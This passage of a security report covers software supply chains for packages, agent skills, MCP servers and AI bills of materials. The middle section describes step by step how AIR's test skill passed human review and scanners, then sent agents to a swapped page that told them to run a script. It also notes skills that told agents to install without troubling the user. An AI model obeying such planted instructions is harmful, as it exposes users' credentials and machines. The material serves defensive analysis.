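| Registry signatures in their current form | 2022 | 12 | No single incident |
| Provenance | 2023 | 13 | The event-stream package on npm differed from its public source (2018) |
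| Trusted publishing | 2025 | 15 | A fake npm email tricked a maintainer of eslint-config-prettier into giving up a publishing token (2025) |
| Withdrawal of classic access tokens | 2025 | 15 | The Shai-Hulud worm spread through stolen credentials (2025) |

Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough. npm left it optional for about five years. Within weeks of the 2021 hijackings, GitHub, which had bought npm the year before, announced that it would require two-factor login for popular packages.

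npm makes the registry signatures itself. They prove that a package came from npm unchanged, but not who wrote it. Trusted publishing does more to tie a release to its source, and npm now accepts it from other build services, such as CircleCI, as well as GitHub's.

npm's classic tokens were long-lived keys that let a program publish without a person logging in. The Shai-Hulud worm showed how dangerous they were in September 2025. Once it had a maintainer's credentials, it published infected versions of that person's other packages. The first wave reached roughly 200 packages, and a second wave in November reached several hundred more. npm revoked the remaining classic tokens in December.

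PyPI had offered trusted publishing since April 2023, more than two years before npm did, so ignorance can't explain all of these delays. The controls also have limits. Badlani and Bansal cite a report that 633 malicious npm package versions passed provenance checks on 19 May 2026, about a week after the TanStack attack.

All six controls concern who publishes a package and how. None requires a person to read it, and anyone with an account can still publish a new package on npm unreviewed. A marketplace that lists plugins without human review therefore falls short of Debian's standards but not npm's.

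Many MCP servers are npm or PyPI packages, so their publishers use the same logins, tokens and provenance as any other package publisher. Badlani and Bansal, who work in security at Figma and Webflow, therefore go too far when they argue that supply-chain security is starting over with AI agents, with none of npm's controls. Their claim fits skills better, because people often install them straight from a Git repository or from a marketplace with its own rules.

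### What three catalogues require

The best-documented skill marketplace is ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Early in 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) described ClawHub as requiring no formal review, signature or list of permissions from publishers. Its rules have changed a great deal since then. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* covers reports and removals, and its *Security Audits* covers scanning.

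The table compares ClawHub with the official MCP registry, which is a central list of MCP servers, and with Microsoft's marketplace for the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code).

| | ClawHub (2026) | Official MCP registry (at its 2025 launch) | VS Code Marketplace (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's identity | An account; optional link to a GitHub repository and build job | Proof of control over a GitHub account or web domain | An account; optional badge for proven owners of a domain |
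| Review before listing | Automated | None of the server's code | Automated |
| Scanning | Three outside scanners and ClawHub's own | Left to package registries and other catalogues | Antivirus engines and a trial run in an isolated machine |
| Signing | Proposed in May 2026 | None | The marketplace signs each extension and the editor checks it |
| Removal | Hides or withdraws listings and bans accounts | Maintainers remove malware, spam and impersonators | Removes extensions and has the editor uninstall malicious ones |
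| Protection of names | A plugin's prefix must match its owner; staff settle disputes | Names tied to the GitHub account or domain | Blocks names that imitate well-known publishers |

The MCP registry can verify that a server listed under a company's domain comes from whoever controls that domain, but it doesn't store the server's code, so it leaves scanning to others. The VS Code Marketplace has the most complete set of controls, which suggests that a catalogue open to all publishers can still check what they submit.

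Other catalogues differ in how they check what they list. Vercel, a web hosting company, has built three scanners into its skill registry, skills.sh. In early 2026, Open VSX, an independent source of extensions for Cursor and other editors, announced checks before publication. Until then it had relied mainly on removing bad extensions after complaints. GitHub's *gh skill publish* describes a command that validates skills and releases them on GitHub. The checks it lists cover names, required fields and format, so a skill that steals passwords could pass if it met those requirements.

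### Missing checks and checks that came too early

In April 2026, OX Security, a company that sells software security products, reported submitting a proof-of-concept malicious entry to eleven MCP marketplaces. According to Badlani and Bansal, nine accepted it without any review. The test covered only getting listed, so it doesn't show how many people would have installed the server or how soon someone would have reported it. But a listing puts an attacker's server in search results next to genuine tools, and nine of the eleven marketplaces required only a completed form to get one.

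Two months later AIR Security, the company that went on to disclose Plugin4Shell, tried a harder case in which a person had to approve the submission and scanners had a chance to inspect it. The Hacker News (2026) described the experiment:

1. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to design a web page with Stitch, a real Google tool.
2. It submitted the skill to a collection of 156 skills on GitHub that about 36,000 users had starred. The maintainers accepted it after a few days.
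3. The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following instructions at a web address that belonged to AIR. At first this address led to Google's genuine documentation.
4. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into skills.sh, all rated the skill safe.
5. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
6. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with one that told agents to download and run a script.

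The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which counted about 26,000 agents this way. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and AIR was about to launch its own marketplace.

For *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checked the traces on GitHub. In September the skill file was still online. It contained no malicious code, and the only thing wrong with it was the address of the documentation it linked to. The file told the agent to trust that documentation above all else and to handle the installation without troubling the user. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often.

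Pinning the skill to a fixed version would not have protected anyone, because the skill never changed. Anthropic's documentation already warned that skills that fetch outside pages are risky for this reason. The trick is older than agent skills. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, cites a study of more than 90,000 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which found that developers could change the service behind a skill after Amazon had approved it.

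Criminals have used a simpler version of the same idea. In August 2026 Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, reported such a campaign on skills.sh. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* explains that the attackers copied existing skills under similar names and left the copies harmless until many people had installed them. They then added instructions to steal passwords, cloud credentials and access keys.

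One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. That figure can overstate the number of victims, because one person can install a skill many times and some installs may have come before the malicious change. Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty listings that it believes the attackers were holding for later use. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had identified, but anyone who had already installed one had to delete it by hand.

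Scanning each new version before release would be a natural defence against this campaign, but only if the scanner recognised the change. AIR's skill needs a different remedy because no new version reached the marketplace.

### A tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace

Cursor, an AI code editor based on VS Code, has its own extension marketplace. On 29 October 2026, attackers used the marketplace to distribute an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension under the real extension's name. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the copy was available for about eleven hours and affected at most 5,000 users.

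The attackers never submitted the extension for publication. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, describes how they got an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, which ran AI models for Cursor. The key let them read a shared data store, where they found credentials for some of Cursor's internal services. They used another stolen credential to put their files directly into the cache from which the marketplace served downloads. They did not compromise Anthropic, Open VSX or Microsoft's marketplace.

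The altered extension tried to give the attackers lasting remote access through SSH. This failed on most machines because the malware had bugs and lacked administrator rights. It still sent the attackers details of the computer and added their key to the list of keys allowed to log in. Cursor took the marketplace offline, replaced its credentials and rebuilt the service.

The editor could have detected the altered file by checking a signature from Anthropic after each download. Better review or scanning at submission would have made no difference.

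### How common malicious skills are

The published share of skills found to be malicious ranges from about one in 600 to nearly one in eight. Bhardwaj collects several of these counts, including the largest academic one, and VentureBeat reports one by Snyk. Snyk and Koi Security both sell security products, and most of the researchers behind the ClawHub count work for OpenClaw or NVIDIA, whose scanner ClawHub uses.

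| Count (all 2026) | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic study of several platforms, February | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi Security, ClawHub, around the start of February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi Security, ClawHub, mid-February | More than 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
| Snyk, February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues, ClawHub, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

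Most of the difference comes from one campaign, ClawHavoc, which used the marketplace to spread a program that steals credentials. It accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills in Koi's first count. Of the other 2,522 skills, six were malicious, or about 0.2%, which is close to the academic figure and to ClawHub's own. The normal rate seems to be a few in a thousand, but a single determined group can multiply it within days when publishing is free.

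The May count leaves out skills that ClawHub had already removed. Antiy, a Chinese security company, counted 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's historical repository.

Larger percentages usually count more than malicious skills. One study of 42,447 skills found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of them, using a tool whose findings were correct 86.7% of the time. Airia's *Skills are the new supply chain. The marketplace is not ready* (2026) reports that 10.7% of 46,316 skills failed a check on where they send data. Airia, which sells AI security products, counted both skills that carried malware and skills that had accidentally published their own passwords.

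There seems to be no equivalent count of malicious MCP servers. The figures Badlani and Bansal cite concern quality and exposure. A census of 17,468 servers in early 2026 rated 12.9% "high trust", but the others weren't necessarily harmful. Trend Micro, which also sells security products, found about 7,000 servers reachable from the internet in April 2026, up from 1,467 six months earlier.

### Why instructions are hard to scan

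A malware scanner works best on targets with a clear definition, such as a known malicious file or a function that starts another program. Malicious written instructions are harder to define because an attacker can reword a sentence endlessly without changing what an agent will do, and the same sentence can be harmless in one skill and harmful in another. For example, "Send the notes to this address" is expected in a skill that shares meeting notes but would be theft in a skill that checks spelling.

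*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) calls signatures, SBOMs and provenance "fundamentally blind to the semantic layer" because they can confirm that a skill arrived intact but not how an agent will interpret it.

ClawHub's data show that behaviour that looks malicious often has an innocent explanation. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that uses a language model to judge instructions, flagged possible data theft in 1,196 skills that ClawHub later rated clean and in 996 that it rated suspicious. One skill got the highest possible risk score for copying a user's meeting notes with the user's own login, which it openly offered to do. A skill for controlling Roku televisions, by a known OpenClaw maintainer, was marked suspicious because it could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram and didn't make this clear.

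Koc and colleagues compared SkillSpector with VirusTotal, which runs about 70 antivirus engines, and with a static analyser that looks for dangerous patterns in code and text. At least one of the three flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but all three flagged only 468. Some disagreement was inevitable because SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills and the other two flagged fewer than 8% each. But VirusTotal and the static analyser flagged similar numbers (5,225 and 4,434) and still had only 586 in common.

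Koc and colleagues also argue that the scanners catch different dangers, because VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector flagged only 14. This evidence is weaker than it looks because SkillSpector had no result for the other 192, so it flagged every malicious skill it assessed. The verdicts on which skills were malicious also came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so they are a poor test of which scanner was right.

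Attackers can also test a package against the scanners before publishing it. In *The sorry state of skill distribution*, Judson and Hess (2026) announced in June that they had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. According to The Hacker News's summary of their argument, a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep adjusting the package until it passes. Antivirus software has the same weakness, but rewording a paragraph in a skill takes less expertise than disguising a program.

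VentureBeat reports that none of three leading skill scanners treated the test files bundled with a skill as code that might run. This oversight has nothing to do with language, and the scanners' makers could correct it with ordinary methods.

Bhardwaj's tool checks only whether a skill can reach anything beyond what it declares it needs, which avoids having to judge intentions. On 540 test skills, half of them malicious, it raised no false alarms, and its published scores imply that it caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones. A skill that declares that it needs internet access and then misuses it could still pass. The approach would work better if agents also enforced the declared limits while a skill was running.

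### The case for open publication

Anyone can publish on ClawHub, but OpenClaw tells publishers to expect new releases to stay unavailable to users until automated checks finish.

The operators also argue that a powerful skill isn't necessarily a bad one. Many useful skills need passwords, run commands or send data elsewhere, so a marketplace that refused them all would be safe but nearly useless. ClawHub's audit instead checks whether a skill discloses its powers and whether they suit its stated purpose. OpenClaw warns users that even a good audit result doesn't guarantee a skill is safe.

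Human review of every skill would be slow. In May, ClawHub rated 25,504 skills suspicious, or 37.8% of its total. At ten minutes each, reviewing those alone would take one person about 4,250 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, not counting updates. That is a serious burden for an open-source project, but a marketplace could still reserve human review for skills with many installs, especially when one changes owners or requests new permissions.

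ClawHub has added controls much faster than npm did. By the end of May, about four months after ClawHavoc, every new skill had to go through automated checks before it appeared in the catalogue. Package publishers can now use trusted publishing, which npm took fifteen years to introduce. OpenClaw also requires a plugin's name prefix to match the publishing account, so a stranger can't release a plugin under another organisation's name. The quick response suggests that safeguards were missing at launch more because of inattention than a settled refusal to pay for them, although by then hundreds of malicious skills had given ClawHub a strong reason of its own to act.

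The linked page in AIR's experiment is still hard to deal with, because ClawHub's audit covers the files a publisher submits and the page was not one of them. A marketplace could require authors to put installation instructions in the package, where scanners can read them and a hash can reveal any later change. Honest authors would then have to publish a new version whenever the instructions changed.

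## Component lists and the government mandates behind them

Users of skills.sh had to delete a malicious skill by hand, which takes minutes on a single laptop. A company with thousands of machines first has to find out which ones have the skill, so it needs a record of what each machine runs.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of ordinary software. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models, datasets and sometimes agent tools. Governments have promoted both. Their rules have led companies to produce more SBOMs, but few buyers use them. Nobody appears to have counted AIBOMs.

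### Finding a flaw with an SBOM

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with 17 partner agencies, sets out what a component list should contain. Some fields record who wrote the list, when and with what tool. The rest record each component's name, version, producer, identifier, licence and hash, and which other component includes it.

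Suppose a company sells an invoicing program called Invoicer 3.1, with three components.

| Component | Version | Included by |
|---|---|---|
| PDF writer | 2.0 | Invoicer |
| Report builder | 5.2 | Invoicer |
| Log4j | 2.14.1 | Report builder |

Log4Shell affected version 2.14.1 of Log4j. A customer with this SBOM on file could have found the flaw as follows:

1. A search tool compares the affected component and versions with every SBOM the customer holds.
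2. It finds a match in the third row of Invoicer's list.
3. The last column shows that Log4j came with the report builder, so a repair may have to wait for a new version of that component.
4. The customer looks up Invoicer 3.1 in its own inventory of machines, finds it on four servers and restricts access to them until the update arrives.

The second step fails if the SBOM omits Log4j's version number, one of the faults the Cyber Safety Review Board found in real lists. CISA's update tries to fix such faults by adding hashes and asking SBOM authors to mark unknown information clearly. The last step needs a separate record of where the product is installed, because an SBOM describes only the product.

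A match also doesn't prove that the product is at risk. Invoicer might include the faulty part of a component without running it. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 95% of the known flaws in a product's listed components can't be exploited in that product. If so, a customer who called the supplier about 40 matches would waste about 38 of the calls. Suppliers can prevent this by publishing a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which tells customers whether a particular flaw affects a particular product.

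### Who uses the lists

*An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (Xia, Bi and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first studies of practitioners' views on SBOMs, based on 17 interviews and 65 survey responses. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) summarises the findings of such studies, which are that practitioners value the transparency but have trouble with tools, trust and adoption. ENISA's later survey and the 0.03 average for using SBOMs at the nine security-focused companies are consistent with these findings.

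Security teams already struggle to keep up with the flaws their own scanners find on their own machines. By the 95% estimate, an SBOM gives them more work and mostly false leads, and Radanliev and colleagues argue that buyers therefore rarely ask for one. They also point out that buyers expect a product to be secure when they pay for it, so the benefit of an SBOM goes mainly to the product's maker.

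Software makers seem to use SBOMs on a large scale. Dependency-Track, a free tool, looks up each component listed in an SBOM in databases of known flaws. In September 2022, one of those databases was reportedly receiving 202 million requests a month from the tool, and this later rose to 270 million. If each organisation makes about 250 requests a day, the earlier figure implies roughly 27,000 organisations. That estimate depends heavily on the guess of 250 requests, but even a figure several times smaller would mean thousands of organisations use SBOMs. Radanliev and colleagues think most of these users are developers checking their own products. The weakness is therefore in the use of SBOMs between seller and buyer, where Log4Shell also did most of its documented damage.

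### What a model adds to the list

Suppose Invoicer 4.0 gains an assistant that answers questions about unpaid bills. An ordinary SBOM would list the library that runs the model but could easily leave out the model itself. If researchers then found a backdoor in a popular set of weights, the customer would find no match in the SBOM even if the assistant used those weights.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) needs to record a model's weights and the base model its developer started from. It should also cover the training datasets and any adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change how the model behaves. For an agent, it needs to include the standing instructions in the prompt and the tools the agent can call.

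The two main SBOM formats can already record much of this. The OWASP Foundation, a software security organisation, added support for models to its CycloneDX format in 2023. The Linux Foundation added sections for AI and datasets to its SPDX format with version 3.0 in 2024.

| Part of the system | CycloneDX 1.6 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A component of type "machine-learning-model", with hashes | An AI package, with hashes |
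| Base model | A "pedigree" field that lists ancestors | A "descendant of" relationship to another package |
| Datasets | Dataset entries in the model's description, or separate data components | A dataset package, with "trained on" and "tested on" relationships |
| Adapters | No dedicated field, but an author can list one as a second model | No dedicated field, but an author can list one as a second AI package |
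| Prompts | No dedicated field, but an author can attach one as data | No dedicated field, but an author can attach one as a file |
| Tools | Components, or services with addresses and data flows | Packages, for tools that ship as software |

Both formats could describe a model before MCP existed, so the lack of a format is a weak reason for leaving models out of component lists. There is a stronger case for omitting prompts and adapters, because two suppliers could record the same adapter differently and a search tool might recognise only one of the records.

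The base model is the most important addition. Any further training or quantisation changes a model's hash, so a customer who searched for the hash of a compromised base model would miss every model derived from it. To find those models, the customer needs an accurate record of which model each one was derived from, and usually has to trust the supplier to provide it.

Governments took some time to say what a component list for AI should contain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes CISA as saying in 2023 that SBOMs should capture models and their data. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries followed with *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a statement of aims. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the list of fields in May 2026. By comparison, the first official list of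 SBOM fields for software appeared in July 2021, two months after the presidential order that called for it.

The G7 guidance sorts the fields into seven groups, which cover the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The group for models has 13 fields, including the producer, version, hash and training properties. The guidance puts a model's ancestry in the general description, along with its abilities and limitations. If suppliers write that description as ordinary prose, it will be hard to search for every product built on a particular base model.

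No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to show how many organisations produce or use AIBOMs. ENISA's figures for SBOMs in general are not a substitute, because a company may list every library in its product and still omit the model. Most published work consists of proposed formats and prototypes, which suggests that everyday use is still rare.

### Agents that choose tools while they run

A build-time list stays accurate only while the product's parts stay the same, and an agent that can look for tools when it needs them may add parts later. When asked to arrange a payment date, Invoicer's assistant might connect to a calendar server that its developers had never heard of. The AIBOM would list the software that the assistant uses to make such connections but not the calendar server.

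Even a complete list of parts would leave out what matters most about an agent. In Dutta and Moharir's example, an inventory shows that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent may send an external email without approval, run commands or remember private data. SPDX 3.0 has a field for whether an AI system can act without human involvement, but its only possible values are yes, no and unknown.

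Dutta and Moharir propose AgentRiskBOM, which adds a record of the agent's authority to the existing lists. It covers the tools an agent may use and what each can change, which actions need a person's approval, what the agent remembers, what its passwords give access to and which of its actions are logged. Companies can record a hash of a prompt instead of its text and mark fields as unknown. Dutta and Moharir expect that a format that required secret prompts or actual passwords would fail.

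The researchers filled in the record for 13 open-source agents, seven of which combined high independence with powerful tools. They also listed 16 things a reviewer might want to know about an agent and scored each format on how many it could record.

| Format | Score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| SBOM | 1.0 |
| AIBOM | 1.5 |
| ML-BOM (a list for machine learning models) | 2.0 |
| AgentRiskBOM | 14 |

The researchers chose the 16 items and designed the top-scoring format, so its result is unsurprising. The other formats' low scores are more informative because they show how little component lists record about permissions.

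In another test, the researchers made 33 changes to the agents' records, such as removing an approval step or adding a tool, and their program identified the type of change every time. But comparing two structured files is easy, and the test didn't cover the harder problem of making sure that somebody updates the file when the agent changes.

Radanliev and colleagues try to solve that problem by writing the list while the software runs. One program records the starting environment, a second watches for components that load later, and a third checks whether a known flaw can be exploited under those conditions. They propose small additions to CycloneDX and SPDX to hold the results. They call these programs agents, but the programs follow fixed rules and don't learn or set their own goals. The tests used data-analysis software, which can load new components during a run but doesn't use a language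 model to choose them.

The two proposals would work better together. Developers can't predict which tool an agent will pick, but they can decide in advance which ones it may pick from, and the agent's software can enforce that limit. A log can then show which tools the agent used. Without the limit, the owner would learn about a dangerous connection from the log only after the agent had made it.

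### What governments require

The US government came close to a general SBOM requirement in 2021 and then backed away. After SolarWinds, the White House issued Executive Order 14028, which directed the standards agency NIST to write guidance on software supply-chain security, including giving buyers an SBOM for each product. The order also required the president's budget office to make federal agencies follow the guidance when they bought software.

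The budget office's memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), required agencies to obtain a self-attestation before using a supplier's software. This was a signed statement that the supplier followed certain secure practices. Suppliers that could not confirm every practice had to explain what they did instead and plan to close the gap. Radanliev and colleagues write that executive orders mandated SBOMs for government purchases, but this memorandum only let agencies demand an SBOM if they thought the software important enough.

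The White House approved a standard attestation form only in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. The Trump administration then dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) explains, and withdrew M-22-18 on 23 January 2026. The replacement, M-26-05 (Vought, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, 2026), still requires agencies to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but lets each agency decide whether to ask for attestations or SBOMs.

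Under a footnote in M-26-05, an agency that asks for a cloud platform's SBOM should have the contract require a list of what is running in the live service. That is closer to what is needed for an AI agent than a list made at build time, although the memorandum doesn't mention agents.

The European Union has gone further with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Most of its other duties, including producing an SBOM, apply from 11 December 2027. The manufacturer keeps the SBOM in its technical files for the authorities and doesn't have to give it to customers.

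The Act requires an SBOM to cover only the top-level dependencies. For Invoicer, that means the PDF writer and the report builder but not Log4j, which is a dependency of the report builder. A manufacturer could therefore meet the minimum with a list that would not have revealed Log4Shell. CISA's voluntary guidance is stricter and calls for the list to include each component's own components.

Whether these rules reach AI depends mostly on how it is sold.

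| Rule or guidance | Force | Models | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14028 (2021) | Orders to US agencies | Its supply-chain section doesn't name them | Not named |
| M-22-18 (2022 to January 2026) | Attestation compulsory, SBOM optional | Not named, but its definition of software includes applications and cloud services that contain a model | The same |
| M-26-05 (2026) | SBOM optional | Not named | Not named |
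| Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | Binding on manufacturers | Covered inside a product; unclear for weights sold alone | Covered when sold as a software product, but many purely online services fall outside |
| G7 guidance (May 2026) | Voluntary | Covered in detail | Partly covered, through fields for system components, data flows and communication between agents |
| CISA's minimum elements (July 2026) | Voluntary | Covered as software, with model details left to other guidance | The same |

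It is unclear whether the Act covers weights sold alone in Europe, because it defines software in terms of computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads. The Act also largely excludes free models that nobody offers commercially. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the EU's separate AI Act has binding duties that overlap with the G7 list, so some companies may have to collect the same information anyway.

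The most detailed guidance on models is voluntary, and the binding rules were written mainly for ordinary software. A company that sells a chatbot to a US agency today may never have to name the model inside it.

### Security or paperwork?

Vought called the processes under M-22-18 "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that they didn't cover insecure hardware and discouraged agencies from setting requirements to suit their own risks. His criticism has some merit, because a supplier's statement that it follows good practice doesn't show whether a particular release is safe. SolarWinds might well have signed such a statement in good faith while its build system was compromised.

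Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, disagrees about the burden. He runs SAFECode, a software security industry group whose main concern had been that the form covered too few of NIST's recommended practices. He argues that a company with a mature security programme would already meet the requirements and only had to say so. One form was also valid for the entire government, so if each agency now writes its own, suppliers will spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on security. Morrison Foerster, in *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), also expects more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government.

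Lipner's argument is stronger for large suppliers than for small ones, which may not have a mature programme. Vought gave no figures for the cost, and Lipner gave none for breaches avoided. The policy was "unproven" partly because the standard form had been in use for less than two years.

Attestations and SBOMs also differ enough that arguments against one don't all apply to the other. When a new flaw is announced, a buyer can search an SBOM's list of components within minutes, but can do little with an attestation, which is a promise of good practice. M-22-18 required attestations and left SBOMs optional, which was the wrong priority for a flaw like Log4Shell.

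ENISA's survey suggests that a mandate can get companies to produce SBOMs. The survey is much weaker evidence that a mandate will make companies safer, since few buyers receive the lists and the Act won't require suppliers to send them. The Act is most likely to improve security through manufacturers, which must also fix vulnerabilities in their products and can use their own SBOMs to find them. A mandate for AIBOMs would probably work the same way, with the biggest gains at companies that build on other people's models.

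### Chinese models in American products

In November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. They began investigating in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They are concerned about dependence on China, but the report is also a good test of what component lists could do for AI, because a company can't remove a model without knowing where it runs.

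The foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. Inspectors can identify network equipment by its label, but the chairs argue that models will be harder to trace because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

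Purchasing records are little help either. Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the three companies in the report, said they had never paid a Chinese developer for a model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Yet Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.

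DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. It counted 25 families of Chinese models in serious use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and running costs per family. A spending threshold makes sense for measuring dependence but not for security, because a small model with a backdoor can do a lot of damage even if it costs much less than $5,000 to run. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) for each product would also include the small models.

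The third company, Anysphere, which makes the Cursor code editor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the report, the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A customer that had banned Chinese models could have unknowingly broken its own rule by using Composer 2. An agency's software inventory, which M-26-05 still requires, could also list Cursor correctly but omit Moonshot's model.

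The number of other products like this is unknown. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the report's figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the previous year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company may download a model many times while another may download it once and serve millions of people.

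Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs' 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where models come from. The chairs also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. That ban would depend on component lists, because a contractor can't promise to avoid a model that its suppliers haven't told it about.

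The Trump administration has considered a simpler rule. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report, describes a plan to make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials hoped this would discourage use of the models without formally banning them. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. A public notice would have told Cursor's users about Moonshot, but without a version or hash it would do little to help find a flawed release. The plan also fits poorly with the administration's decision ten months earlier to drop a standard software disclosure form as too burdensome.

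The need for a list doesn't depend on the chairs' view of China, because a customer would need the same information if researchers found a backdoor in an American or European model. The chairs' case also deserves some caution. A model's country of origin isn't a security flaw, and the committees themselves say that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Airbnb says its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses only a few Chinese ones, through approved American providers.

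Removing a model can also be slow, even after a company has found it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. An AIBOM can show which products contain a model, but companies have to plan for replacing it when they design the product.

Of the three companies, Anysphere's case gives the clearest evidence about why these lists are missing. Its customers had to learn from an outsider which model it had started from, although Anysphere knew and could have recorded it in either CycloneDX or SPDX. Neither ignorance nor the lack of a suitable format explains the omission.

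## Who bears the cost of weak security and who gains from speed

Anysphere knew which base model it had used, but its customers were the ones who needed a record of it. Economists who study security explain cases like this by pointing out that the people who could prevent a loss are often not the people who suffer it. If the economists are right, teaching developers about past breaches will do little good unless something also changes who bears the losses from future breaches.

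### When somebody else pays for the breach

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) describes this as moral hazard. Staff at British banks knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they had little reason to be careful.

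An example with invented numbers shows how this can stop a publisher from adopting a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose the safeguard costs the publisher 10 and prevents an expected loss of 100, for a net gain of 90 across the publisher and its users. The publisher bears only 5% of the loss, and its users bear the rest. It would spend 10 to save itself 5, so it leaves the safeguard out even if it fully understands the risk.

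In general, a publisher that looks only at its own costs adopts a safeguard when

s × L > c

where s is its share of the loss, L is the expected loss that the safeguard prevents and c is the cost. With these numbers, the publisher would need to bear more than 10% of the loss. A law could raise its share to that level, or engineers could bring the cost below 5. The second route already looks open for some AI safeguards, since hashing a model during download added less than 0.1% to the time in Kliukovkin's tests. A publisher that omits something so cheap probably has another reason.

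Users with weak security can also harm other people. Both papers cite the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people would pay for antivirus software to protect their own computers but would pay hardly anything to stop those computers from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. Package maintainers are in a similar position, because much of the benefit of a login that kept out the Shai-Hulud worm would have gone to the strangers who installed their packages.

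### Buyers who cannot see quality

Users can reward careful publishers only if they can tell which ones are careful. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how badly a market can work when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, using the example of good used cars and "lemons".

In Akerlof's model, a car's quality, x, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2. An owner values the car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car has a price that would benefit both. But only the owner knows x. If the going price is 1, owners sell only the cars they value at 1 or less, and the average quality of the cars on offer is 0.5. A buyer who knows this will pay no more than 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. At that price, owners of the better cars withdraw them and the average falls again. Whatever the going price, buyers will offer less, so nobody trades.

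Anderson and Moore argue that software buyers have no reason to believe a vendor's claims about security, and that often the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is either. Buyers therefore won't pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to invest in it.

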